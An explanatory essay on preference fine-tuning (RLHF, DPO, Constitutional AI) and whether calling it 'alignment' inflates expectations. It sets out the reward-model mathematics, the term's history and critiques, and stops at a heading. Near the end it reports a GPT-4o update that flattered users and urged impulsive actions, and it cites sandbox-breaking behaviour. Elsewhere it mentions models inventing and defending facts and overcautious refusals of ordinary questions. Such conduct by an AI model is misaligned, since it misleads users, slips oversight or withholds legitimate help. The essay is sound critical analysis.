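# Calling Preference Fine-Tuning "Alignment": Effects on Public, Investor and Regulatory Expectations

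## What is preference fine-tuning, and what can "alignment" mean?

Preference fine-tuning means training a language model further on judgements about which of several answers is better. Since 2022, AI companies have called this training "alignment", often "alignment with human values". The question is whether that name leads the public, investors, regulators and researchers to expect more from the training than anyone has shown it to deliver, and to act on those expectations.

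### Where the training fits

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, to predict the next word or word fragment. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and then Italy.

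Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Lambert divides it into instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reply in question-and-answer form; preference fine-tuning, which largely shapes style and the tastes that people find hard to put into words; and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known form of preference fine-tuning. In early 2023 it received most of the attention given to post-training. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert calls it "just one piece of post-training". Preference fine-tuning is therefore only one possible cause of a finished model's good behavior, and it is easy to give it too much credit.

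### RLHF, step by step

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the method's first well-known product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the recipe in enough detail to follow.

Preference fine-tuning starts with demonstrations. Paid workers write good answers to prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate those answers. For InstructGPT, this step used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the workers.

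The model then produces several answers to one prompt, and a worker ranks them. OpenAI's workers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. About 40 contractors did this work after passing a screening test. They had written instructions and could raise doubts with the researchers in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, warns against treating such data as ground truth. People make these judgements under instructions, within a culture and under time pressure, and a rater may reward an answer for sounding confident when it is wrong.

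Next the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, and r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88, and if it is higher by 5, the probability is more than 0.99. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

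The last step is optimisation. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. No human rates anything at this point. The algorithm tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. The symbol π stands for the model being trained, represented by the probabilities it gives each possible answer, and π_start stands for the same model before this step. E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward, averaged over many prompts and the answers π gives to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_start. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π_start(y) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The developers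 choose β, a positive number. A larger β keeps π closer to π_start, even where moving further away would raise the reward.

The penalty limits how far the language model drifts from the kind of text the reward model learned from. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the reward model is accurate only for such text, so its scores mean little elsewhere. The penalty also keeps the answers varied.

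### Seventy raters out of a hundred

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and 70 of them prefer answer A. The reward model fits these votes best when the sigmoid of the reward gap, r_A − r_B, equals 0.7, which makes the gap ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap is the only information about the pair that passes to the next step.

How strongly the model then favours A depends on β and on where the model started. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution: the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If A and B are the only possible answers, the new odds of A against B are the old odds multiplied by (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). A few cases:

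| Starting model, A to B | β | Trained model, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1 | 70 to 30 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.5 | 84 to 16 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.1 | more than 99.9 to less than 0.1 |
| 80 to 20 | 1 | 90 to 10 |
| 20 to 80 | 1 | 37 to 63 |

In the bottom row, seven in ten raters preferred A and the training ran exactly as designed, but the model still mostly answers B because it leaned that way to begin with. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the starting model's bias persists even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the minority's answer almost disappears. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a split of 51 to 49 is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time.

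Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is asked. Xiao and colleagues want the model's answers to match the raters' split, and propose a different penalty that would achieve this. That seems fair for a choice between coffee and tea. But Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half the population believes a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time. The objective cannot distinguish a split over taste from a split over fact.

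The fitted gap doesn't record the raters' reasons either. Perhaps the 70 liked answer A because it was short, and the 30 liked answer B because it mentioned a risk. Or perhaps all 100 were wavering, and each would choose A seven times in ten. The gap is 0.85 in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the mathematics, restates the general result that paired comparisons alone cannot recover the underlying mix of preferences when raters differ. A reward model trained on thousands of pairs may well learn that raters tend to like warnings, but it cannot learn which raters liked them or why.

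*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". Its example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The chatbot's customers are mostly well off, and most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so training teaches it to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college. Each vote records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly, so a mild preference held by many outweighs a desperate one held by few. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting scores an answer by how often, on average, it beats the alternatives. RLHF is therefore a kind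 of election, even if no one intended it to be. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failures that come with this voting rule, including "minority erasure" and an incentive for raters to vote tactically.

InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The 0.85 reflects only those raters' views of answers A and B.

The example is a best case, in which the reward gap accurately reflects a 70 to 30 split. Real data usually contain less information. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most InstructGPT comparisons, so those comparisons could not record a split. Where several people judge the same pair, developers commonly take a majority vote, which discards the 30 dissenting votes before training. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two such datasets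 and found that raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from taste or unclear prompts, and little came from error. For example, when a prompt asked whether gold or silver makes the better necklace for a gift, some raters preferred a 356-word answer and others a 53-word one. Reward models trained on these data gave contested pairs reward gaps much like those of pairs on which everyone agreed, even when trained on all the individual votes.

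### Two variants

Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same objective but is simpler to carry out. They rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward as β × log(π(y)/π_start(y)), plus a term that cancels in any comparison between two answers. Developers can then train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method still relies on the raters' votes and the Bradley–Terry formula, so it also misses whatever the votes leave out.

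With AI feedback, a language model compares the answers, using principles or a rubric written by people. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its Claude models. Human influence comes through one document, and how the judging model applies it, rather than through thousands of small choices. Outsiders can read the document if the company publishes it, but the method doesn't settle who writes it or on whose behalf.

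### Four meanings of "alignment"

In language research, aligning two sentences used to mean matching their words, such as those of a Chinese sentence and its English translation, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. The same book now has a chapter on "alignment" in the general sense of fitting a model's outputs to human expectations, with "human preference alignment" as one of its two main branches. Other researchers use the word more broadly. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists what researchers say a model should align with: standards, wants, motives, intents, goals, several kinds of preference, social norms, values, and the prevention of catastrophe. Four meanings cover most of this range.

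One meaning of "alignment" is that the model does what the user intends. This was the stated aim of InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues interpreted intent broadly, to include unspoken wishes such as not being told falsehoods.

The procedure directly produces alignment with raters' preferences. This differs from alignment with users' intent because the raters are not the users. A rater reads a stranger's prompt, guesses what the stranger wanted, and picks an answer in line with the company's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

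Alignment with human values is the broader notion, in which a model acts as it morally ought to. The word "value" can be confusing here because in reinforcement learning, as Lambert notes, it means a numerical estimate of future reward. Papers on RLHF use the word in both senses without always saying which.

The last meaning is the absence of dangerous goals. In this sense, a capable system is aligned if it would not pursue anything disastrous even when people could no longer check or correct it. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that work on 2022 models did not directly address problems that arise only with systems more capable than people, but they hoped RLHF would become a building block for solving them.

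Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives reasons to doubt that a model which serves its users well is at least on the way to serving humanity. He asks what a machine should follow when it acts for just one person. Instructions can be taken too literally, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Intentions are better, but people intend foolish and harmful things. Revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour, can reflect addiction, malice, or having learned to expect little. The preferences a person would have if rational and well informed would be free of mistakes but could still be cruel. A person's objective interests are a better guide, but stealing may be in somebody's interest. Gabriel settles on values, meaning what the machine morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it,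 which raises the question of whose values to use when reasonable people disagree.

Raters' choices do not exactly fit any category on this list. They are closest to revealed preferences, but they come from paid strangers rather than the user. Gabriel's more general point still applies to them. People's choices can be mistaken or morally wrong, so learning from them cannot by itself make a machine ethical, and someone still has to decide which choices should count.

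### One request, four verdicts

A shopkeeper who sells a herbal sleep tea might ask a model for an advertisement implying that doctors recommend it, though none do. The model might write the advertisement, or decline and offer an honest one.

| Meaning of "aligned" | Writes the misleading advertisement | Declines, offers an honest one |
|---|---|---|
| With the user's intent | Yes | No |
| With raters' preferences | Depends on the raters' instructions | Depends on the raters' instructions |
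| With human values | No, on most views, since it deceives buyers | Yes, on most views |
| Free of dangerous goals | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The entry for raters is less evasive than it looks, because OpenAI changed its instructions to them. It told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when it was collecting training data for InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The misleading advertisement could therefore have won its comparison during training and lost it during evaluation, even if no rater's own views had changed. The resulting model usually did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm, and Ouyang and colleagues listed this as perhaps its greatest limitation. Later developers trained their models to refuse more, which moves a model from the left-hand column to the right. By the standard of intent, this makes the model less aligned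 for the shopkeeper, who wanted the doctors included.

Changing the rater's instructions would not change the entry for dangerous goals, because the rater compares two pieces of text. A model with no aims of its own and a model with bad aims could both write the polite refusal, and both would earn the same reward.

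## How did preference fine-tuning come to be called alignment, and who objected?

"Alignment" named an unsolved problem before companies used the word for a kind of training. In the mid-2010s Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about "value alignment". He worried that a very capable machine would pursue whatever objective its designers gave it, and that people are bad at writing down objectives that match what they care about. Russell also founded CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* (Grietzer, 2024) attributes to CHAI a view of the future in which an advanced AI agent has either learned human values or has a motive to take over, so teaching it the right values would solve almost everything else.

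The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, called a system "aligned" if it was smarter than humans and reliably pursued beneficial goals. No such system existed, so nobody could take the word to describe a product on sale.

Paul Christiano, who later connected this research with OpenAI's products, at first wrote about "AI control". He switched to "alignment" in 2017 after a colleague objected to "control", and later narrowed the new term's meaning. As Jessica Dai recounts in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Christiano's 2018 definition of "intent alignment" required only that an AI be trying to do what a human wants it to do, not that it succeed. An assistant who tries to please an employer by buying apples is aligned in this sense even if the employer prefers oranges.

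The narrower definition made the word much easier to apply. Russell's problem concerned human values in general, which nobody knows how to write down. Because Christiano's definition concerned an AI and its operator, it applied as easily to a language model handling a customer's request as to a superintelligence.

Filan (2021), introducing a podcast interview, said that Christiano had gone to OpenAI to research alignment after finishing a doctorate in 2017, and eventually ran its language model alignment team. Christiano and colleagues had published an early form of RLHF in 2017, for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it to train models that summarise text. They regarded this work as alignment research. The product's use of the term therefore probably came from the researchers, and there is no sign that a marketing department invented it.

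### The launch of 27 January 2022

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT as the new default on its API, the service through which paying developers use its models. OpenAI pointed out that predicting text is different from doing what a user asks, and concluded that its earlier models "aren't aligned with their users". It said RLHF had made the new models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and that this was the first time its alignment research had been "applied to our product".

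Customers had been able to try InstructGPT models for more than a year, so the news was that these models had become the default. According to a footnote, the models on sale were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method that OpenAI had not yet described.

OpenAI used the word in several ways in this post. "Alignment research" is a field, and "aligning the models" is a task engineers carry out. "More aligned" treats alignment as a quantity, and "far from fully aligned", from the post's list of limitations, implies that the quantity has a maximum. OpenAI also called the loss of performance on some academic tests after fine-tuning an "alignment tax". Calling this a tax rather than a side effect assumes that the model has gained some alignment in exchange.

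### What the InstructGPT paper found

The accompanying paper by Ouyang and colleagues supplied the evidence. They trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Raters compared its answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples.

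This result holds up well as a finding about what raters prefer, and Ouyang and colleagues checked two obvious ways it could mislead. The raters might have favoured InstructGPT because it was trained on their own preferences, but a new group who had produced no training data favoured it at about the same rate. The prompts might also have suited InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

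On other measures the results were mixed. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Tests for social bias showed no significant improvement. Most of this is what one would expect of a model that had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

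Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the definition of alignment "has historically been a vague and confusing topic". They first defined it in terms of the user's intentions. Then, "more practically", they counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, a formula they took from Anthropic researchers. Helpfulness depends on what the user meant, which a rater can only guess, so they used raters' preferences as their main measure. Each substitution is reasonable, and any experimenter would have needed something similar, but within a few paragraphs they had moved from the user's intentions to the raters' choices while still using the word "alignment".

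In a footnote that comes close to explaining the name, Ouyang and colleagues noted that fine-tuning on human data was already common practice, but that other companies did it to make a model perform well for their own purposes, "rather than advancing the alignment of general-purpose ML models". On this account, alignment differs from ordinary fine-tuning largely in its purpose, so two companies could run much the same procedure and only one would be doing alignment.

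### "Who are we aligning to?"

This question is the title of a section of the paper. In answer, Ouyang and colleagues named the raters, themselves and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined what the model was trained on. They pointed out that a customer's interests may conflict with those of the people who use the customer's product. A company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The customers were also not typical of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI drew them from a waitlist that had started with its employees, so they came disproportionately from the employees' networks.

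Ouyang and colleagues said they were "not claiming" that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They thought it impossible to train one system to suit everybody. They tentatively suggested building models that different groups could adapt to their own values, though they recognized that a model adapted by one group might still affect people outside it.

OpenAI put a shorter version in the announcement, where customers and journalists could see it. The company warned that the models might not match the preferences of anyone except the people who had shaped the data, and that training in English had biased InstructGPT towards the values of English speakers. People who later took InstructGPT as proof that RLHF aligns models with human values had to ignore the warnings in both documents.

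### The press coverage

Fortune's story appeared the same day. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, opened with the news that OpenAI had made significant progress on "something called 'The Alignment Problem'". Kahn explained it as the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what humans want, which grows as systems become more capable, and connected it with OpenAI's mission to build artificial general intelligence. Kahn then wrote that OpenAI "already has an alignment problem on its hands" with its one commercial product. In Kahn's example, a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce only more requests of the same kind.

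A problem about future machines more capable than people shared a name with a problem about an irritating text generator, so progress on the text generator counted as progress on "The Alignment Problem". Kahn did report InstructGPT's remaining faults, including false statements, violent prose and the ease of making it more racist on request. Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, also told Kahn that InstructGPT had not completely solved the problem. But Kahn did not discuss whose preferences the model had learned, and mentioned "human reviewers" without saying who they were.

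VentureBeat's reporter was more sceptical, warning that OpenAI had not investigated how the raters' own biases might have entered the training and describing toxicity in AI as "far from a solved problem". Yet the reporter also described small InstructGPT models as producing "better-aligned text than GPT-3". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that simple techniques could "greatly increase the alignment of GPT-3" and that the safer, more aligned models were doing much better in the market. He said further work on alignment would keep increasing the models' capability and intelligence.

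Scale AI (2022), which sells human feedback and had supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, publicised an explanation by Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's first author, that a developer's budget might do more good spent on human feedback than on computing power. In its next heading, the company wrote of alignment's potential to "unlock" model capabilities. OpenAI had used the same verb in its announcement to describe abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out. Within a year of the launch, "alignment" could be a reason to buy training data for better performance, with no reference to danger.

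### Who first called a model "aligned"?

Alignment researchers still disagree about who is to blame for calling present-day models "aligned". On a forum where many of them write, one participant said the habit began with OpenAI and ChatGPT, though Christiano might have contributed. The participant said most senior people in the field had been very hesitant to use the word this way and had complained a lot about it at the time. Others replied with earlier examples. OpenAI had used the word this way in its 2021 paper on Codex, its model for writing computer code, and again in January 2022 with InstructGPT. Anthropic had done so in an April 2022 paper, seven months before ChatGPT.

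Calling preference fine-tuning "alignment" predates ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues quote a 2021 Anthropic paper that used the grander phrase, describing a "text-based assistant that is aligned with human values", before InstructGPT became the default. OpenAI's contribution in January 2022 was to attach the word to a product and announce it to the press.

The idea that companies took the word from an unwilling research community is harder to defend, because prominent members of that community worked on InstructGPT. It was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, under Leike and Ryan Lowe, and Christiano was one of the paper's primary authors. It seems more accurate to say that alignment researchers disagreed among themselves, and that those at companies had products to apply the word to.

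### Christiano's warning

By the time ChatGPT appeared, Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded. In December 2022 he published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022), in which he wrote that he worked on alignment mainly because he saw a 10–20% chance of catastrophe from AI. Companies were using alignment techniques to make their models extremely cautious and inoffensive. He warned that if they presented those models as the great successes of alignment, people who found them annoying might turn against alignment itself, and so against work meant to prevent catastrophe.

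The argument depends on separating the ability to control a model's behavior from how developers use that ability. Successful alignment, as Christiano defines it, would let developers choose whether a model writes sexual content or comments on politics. Those choices are company policy, and people can dislike the policy without disliking the ability. Christiano thought it useful to test alignment methods on current models, and he counted ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts and then defend them as a real case of misalignment.

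One commenter asked OpenAI to state prominently in ChatGPT's interface that the model was aligned to "openai's selection of raters", so that frustrated users would know whom to be angry with. Ouyang and colleagues had already said much the same in their paper, but few ChatGPT users would read it.

Another commenter questioned whether the technique could be separated from the policies. If only a handful of companies can build competitive models, a technique for making models do what their designers want gives those companies more power, so people might reasonably object to both. Christiano replied that a method that could make AI serve all of humanity, but could not make it serve only part of it, was not technically plausible. He thought people who fear how others will use AI should oppose its development rather than hope that nobody can control it. His reply seems right about the technique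 but defends the name less well, since a member of the public who hears that a model is "aligned" is unlikely to think of a technique its owner can use for any purpose.

Casper, in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, accepted the warning about a backlash but rejected a sharp division between work on present systems and work on catastrophic risk. If the same research serves both purposes, the naming problem is harder to fix, because there is no clear point at which to stop calling the work "alignment".

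A commenter on Christiano's post thought the backlash he feared had already begun. Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, and annoyed users were moving towards training their own versions. But filtering data is not preference fine-tuning, and the users were complaining about missing images, not about what the company called its method. *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, by Wang and Göksel, is closer to what Christiano feared. Its title equates the whole idea of alignment with a chatbot's refusals, and the essay opens with a refusal. A single essay can't show how widespread the feeling is, and Wang and Göksel might have attacked the refusals just as fiercely under the name "content policy", though the name did determine which field took the blame.

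### A product improvement under another name?

Christiano worried that people would judge alignment by its products. In The Gradient, Dai makes almost the opposite complaint, suspecting that much of what companies call alignment is product development and that the word makes it seem more important than it is. Dai writes that RLHF is "almost exactly tailored to build better products" and that the original human feedback came from focus groups. Dai also finds it too much of a coincidence that the leading research directions for averting catastrophe make chatbots easier to sell.

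Sutskever had described the same coincidence as good news. Ouyang and colleagues also welcomed it, arguing that companies may not adopt a safety technique that makes their models worse, so one that needs little computation and pleases customers is more likely to be used. Training the largest InstructGPT by RLHF took less than 2% of the computation used to train the original GPT-3 (60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640).

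The two sides disagree about whether making a model pleasant and obedient now will help anyone control a much more capable one later, and they could do so while agreeing on every fact about InstructGPT. If it will help, "alignment" is a fair name for an early step; otherwise, commercial success under that name gives no information about the original problem. Dai doesn't claim to have settled the question, and explicitly declines to say that the methods will never help with concrete harms.

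### A word that anyone can fill

Kirk and colleagues compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an "empty signifier", a word that very different people can support because it has no fixed content and each of them can mean something different by it. Whoever decides what such a word means in practice gains power without having to argue for it. Almost nobody opposes aligning AI with human values, but a company that sets out to do it must decide which values count and who judges the answers.

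"Empty" may be too strong, since the definitions that Kirk and colleagues collect are mostly quite specific. "Ambiguous" would be enough, because the problem is that there are so many definitions. Their point about power still holds, because an ambiguous word can also make a local decision look universal.

Their remedy is to have developers answer two questions about their data. Did raters judge overall quality, or named traits such as honesty? And did the developer define those qualities in detail, or let raters interpret them? The answers give four combinations, with examples from their survey of the literature:

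| | Overall quality | Named traits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer defines the terms | OpenAI's summarisation work: raters pick the better summary under detailed guidance on what makes one good | OpenAI's ChatGPT guidelines: reviewers follow written rules on politics and controversy |
| Raters interpret the terms | A public website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbots | Anthropic's early assistant: raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" mean |

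All four can produce a model that its makers call aligned. In the top row, the model learns something close to company policy, while in the bottom row it learns the unexplained preferences of whichever raters took part. Kirk and colleagues don't favor any of the four, but they recommend that developers report which one they used. They hope this will reduce the "expectations gap" around models described as aligned. They cite InstructGPT as a good example of explaining how raters, researchers and the company shaped the result.

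The scheme would help a researcher choosing a dataset much more than it would help someone who sees the word in a headline, as readers of Fortune did, because the details would be in the same kind of document that few people read in 2022.

### "Simple and memorable"

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) argues that defining an aligned model as "helpful, honest and harmless" mostly moves the vagueness from the word "aligned" to the three criteria. It quotes the Anthropic researchers who proposed the criteria as saying they chose them partly "because they are simple and memorable". In a later paper, Anthropic researchers chose not to define "helpful" and "harmless" and left their meaning to the raters.

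The criteria also change meaning as they are turned into training data. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, "harmless" came to mean the less harmful of two answers, which may still do harm. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict, so an overcautious model may refuse to answer "How do I kill a Linux process", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. Honesty poses a different problem, because a model can learn to write "I'm not sure" as a likely phrase that doesn't reflect how reliable its answer is.

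Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues call preference fine-tuning "woefully insufficient" for safe and ethical AI and object to claims that it makes models conform to human values, though they don't deny that it improves models. The journal version, *Helpful, harmless, honest* (2025), places RLHF within a wider design that includes institutions and working processes as well as the model.

Anthropic's researchers had partly answered the criticism before it appeared. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues themselves report that when the researchers proposed the three criteria, they described the criteria as "at least somewhat subjective" and said that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. Some of the strong wording under attack also comes from other researchers. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues quote a paper by Liu and colleagues for the claim that alignment means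 "ensuring" that models follow human values, a claim that Ouyang and colleagues had expressly avoided. The objection applies most strongly to people who repeat the formula without the reservations.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The developers all defined alignment by helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They rarely said how to rank the three when they conflict, and it was often unclear who had chosen them. Chalkidis complains that the literature often uses "value" as a "weasel word", to present mostly narrow service objectives as universal human values. By 2025 the usage had spread beyond one or two companies, and "alignment" had become the industry's ordinary name for a stage of production.

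### Six problems under one name

Grietzer has a different quarrel with the word, which would remain even if every company were scrupulous about its claims. People in the field use "the Alignment Problem" for at least six problems:

- preventing AI agents from taking over
- making a model's reasoning intelligible to people
- getting a model to do a specified task reliably
- protecting human agency
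- teaching an agent what humans value
- making sure that AI has good effects on society in the long run

These are different, and progress on one may not help with another. Grietzer argues that people who treat them as a single problem assume a theory about which one matters most without having to state it.

Many mainstream researchers would call InstructGPT alignment work because it made GPT-3 more reliable at the task the user set. Researchers worried about AI takeover may dismiss it as safetywashing, which means presenting mainly capability work as progress on safety. Grietzer thinks both camps should say how they believe reliability relates to takeover. Otherwise, they can argue for years over who gets to use the word "alignment".

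Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, also distinguish several senses of alignment in language models, from a technical one in the modelling of text to the prevention of extinction. They find that these senses share a concern with controlling unintended behaviour. This concern worries them more than the ambiguity does, because people who treat the ethics of AI as a matter of control may get worse at broader moral judgement and at deciding politically how they want to live with the technology, and a more precise label for RLHF would not address that.

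### Is it like "cancer research"?

A good general reply to complaints about the name is that research fields are often named after what they hope to achieve or overcome. Cancer research hasn't ended cancer, and its donors don't take the name as a guarantee. A reader of Grietzer's essay made a similar case with "ethics", which covers both designing a system for allocating donated organs and studying what a distant community believes about right and wrong. It is still informative to hear that somebody works in ethics. On this view, "alignment" is a useful broad label, and anyone who needs more detail can ask for it.

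The comparison works for "alignment research" but badly for "aligned model". Doctors name chemotherapy and radiotherapy after what the treatments consist of, and they don't call a patient cured just for finishing a course. A hospital that called all its discharged patients "more cured" would have to justify the claim, even if it added that they were far from fully cured.

OpenAI described InstructGPT as "more aligned", which is only a comparison, and was careful to say how far the models had to go. That makes the announcement much better than most of what followed. But a comparison depends on what is measured. OpenAI had measured instruction-following, truthfulness and toxicity, and InstructGPT had clearly improved on some of these. It had no measurement of whether a more capable successor would have dangerous goals, which was what "alignment" had been about for many of the people who first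 used the word.

Another commenter on Grietzer's essay feared that it was already late to clear up the terminology. A workshop at a major machine learning conference was using "alignment" mostly to mean reliability at tasks. Once a whole profession has learned that RLHF is an alignment technique, a few researchers can't easily restore an older meaning.

### Other names

The alternative terms all have drawbacks. "Post-training" describes when the training happens and implies nothing about the result, but it covers much besides preference fine-tuning and doesn't show that anyone's preferences were involved. "RLHF" is more precise but leaves out methods that don't use reinforcement learning and those in which an AI supplies the feedback. "Preference fine-tuning" describes what developers do, but a newcomer might assume that the preferences are the user's, when they usually belong to raters following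 a company's instructions.

Some researchers would rather rename the original problem and let companies keep "alignment". One reader of Grietzer's essay recommended "AInotkilleveryoneism", a deliberately clumsy name for preventing AI takeover. Another replied that the name would make journalists far less likely to take the field seriously, and preferred to call AI an extinction risk.

The remaining option is to keep the word "alignment" but specify what a model is aligned to and whose judgement that reflects. Kirk and colleagues want researchers to do this, and the commenter who wanted a notice in ChatGPT's interface was asking for the same thing on behalf of users. For InstructGPT, "aligned to the preferences of about 40 contractors, under OpenAI's instructions" would have been accurate.

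By 2026 OpenAI was doing some of this. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, a public document on how the company wants them to behave, and wrote of bringing the models into closer alignment "with these guidelines". OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), from the same month, concerns which instructions a model should obey when those from a user, a developer and a web page conflict. In 2022 the company had announced its work on following instructions under the title "Aligning language models", but now it listed narrower goals, such as "safety steerability" and resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the model reads.

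Two posts from one company are weak evidence of a general change, and OpenAI published the Model Spec tests on a site it calls its Alignment Blog. Still, outsiders can examine a claim that a model is aligned with a published document. They can read the rules, see that OpenAI wrote them, and compare them with the model's answers.

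## How far does the training deliver what the name suggests?

"Alignment" misleads people only if the training falls short of what they take the word to mean. By late 2026 models had become very good at winning approval and much better at doing what users intend, with some alarming exceptions. Nobody had directly measured whether a model shares human values or lacks dangerous goals.

The InstructGPT comparison came close to isolating the effect of preference fine-tuning, but the figures that companies published in 2026 are for finished models, which have been through many kinds of post-training and sometimes have filters around them. For example, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable, the version for general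 use, has stricter classifiers, which are separate programs that block high-risk requests about hacking and most requests about biology research. An older model answers the blocked requests instead. Someone who finds Fable well behaved on these subjects may be seeing the effect of the classifiers.

### Approval is easy to win

Preference fine-tuning is best at getting people to prefer the model's answers, which is what it directly optimises. But approval can rise while the answers get worse. The best-known case is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

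OpenAI said in early May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual tests before launch had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no prelaunch test for flattery and released the update.

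Judged purely by preferences, the update was a success. The clicks came from the model's own users and still pushed it toward flattery, because a click records how an answer felt at the time, not whether the advice was any good a week later. This is evidence against the view that the main fault of RLHF is using a few dozen contractors to stand in for the public. The episode does not show that all human feedback leads to flattery, however. OpenAI's previous mixture of rewards had kept the problem smaller, and user complaints are also human feedback, though slower to arrive.

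### Doing what the user meant

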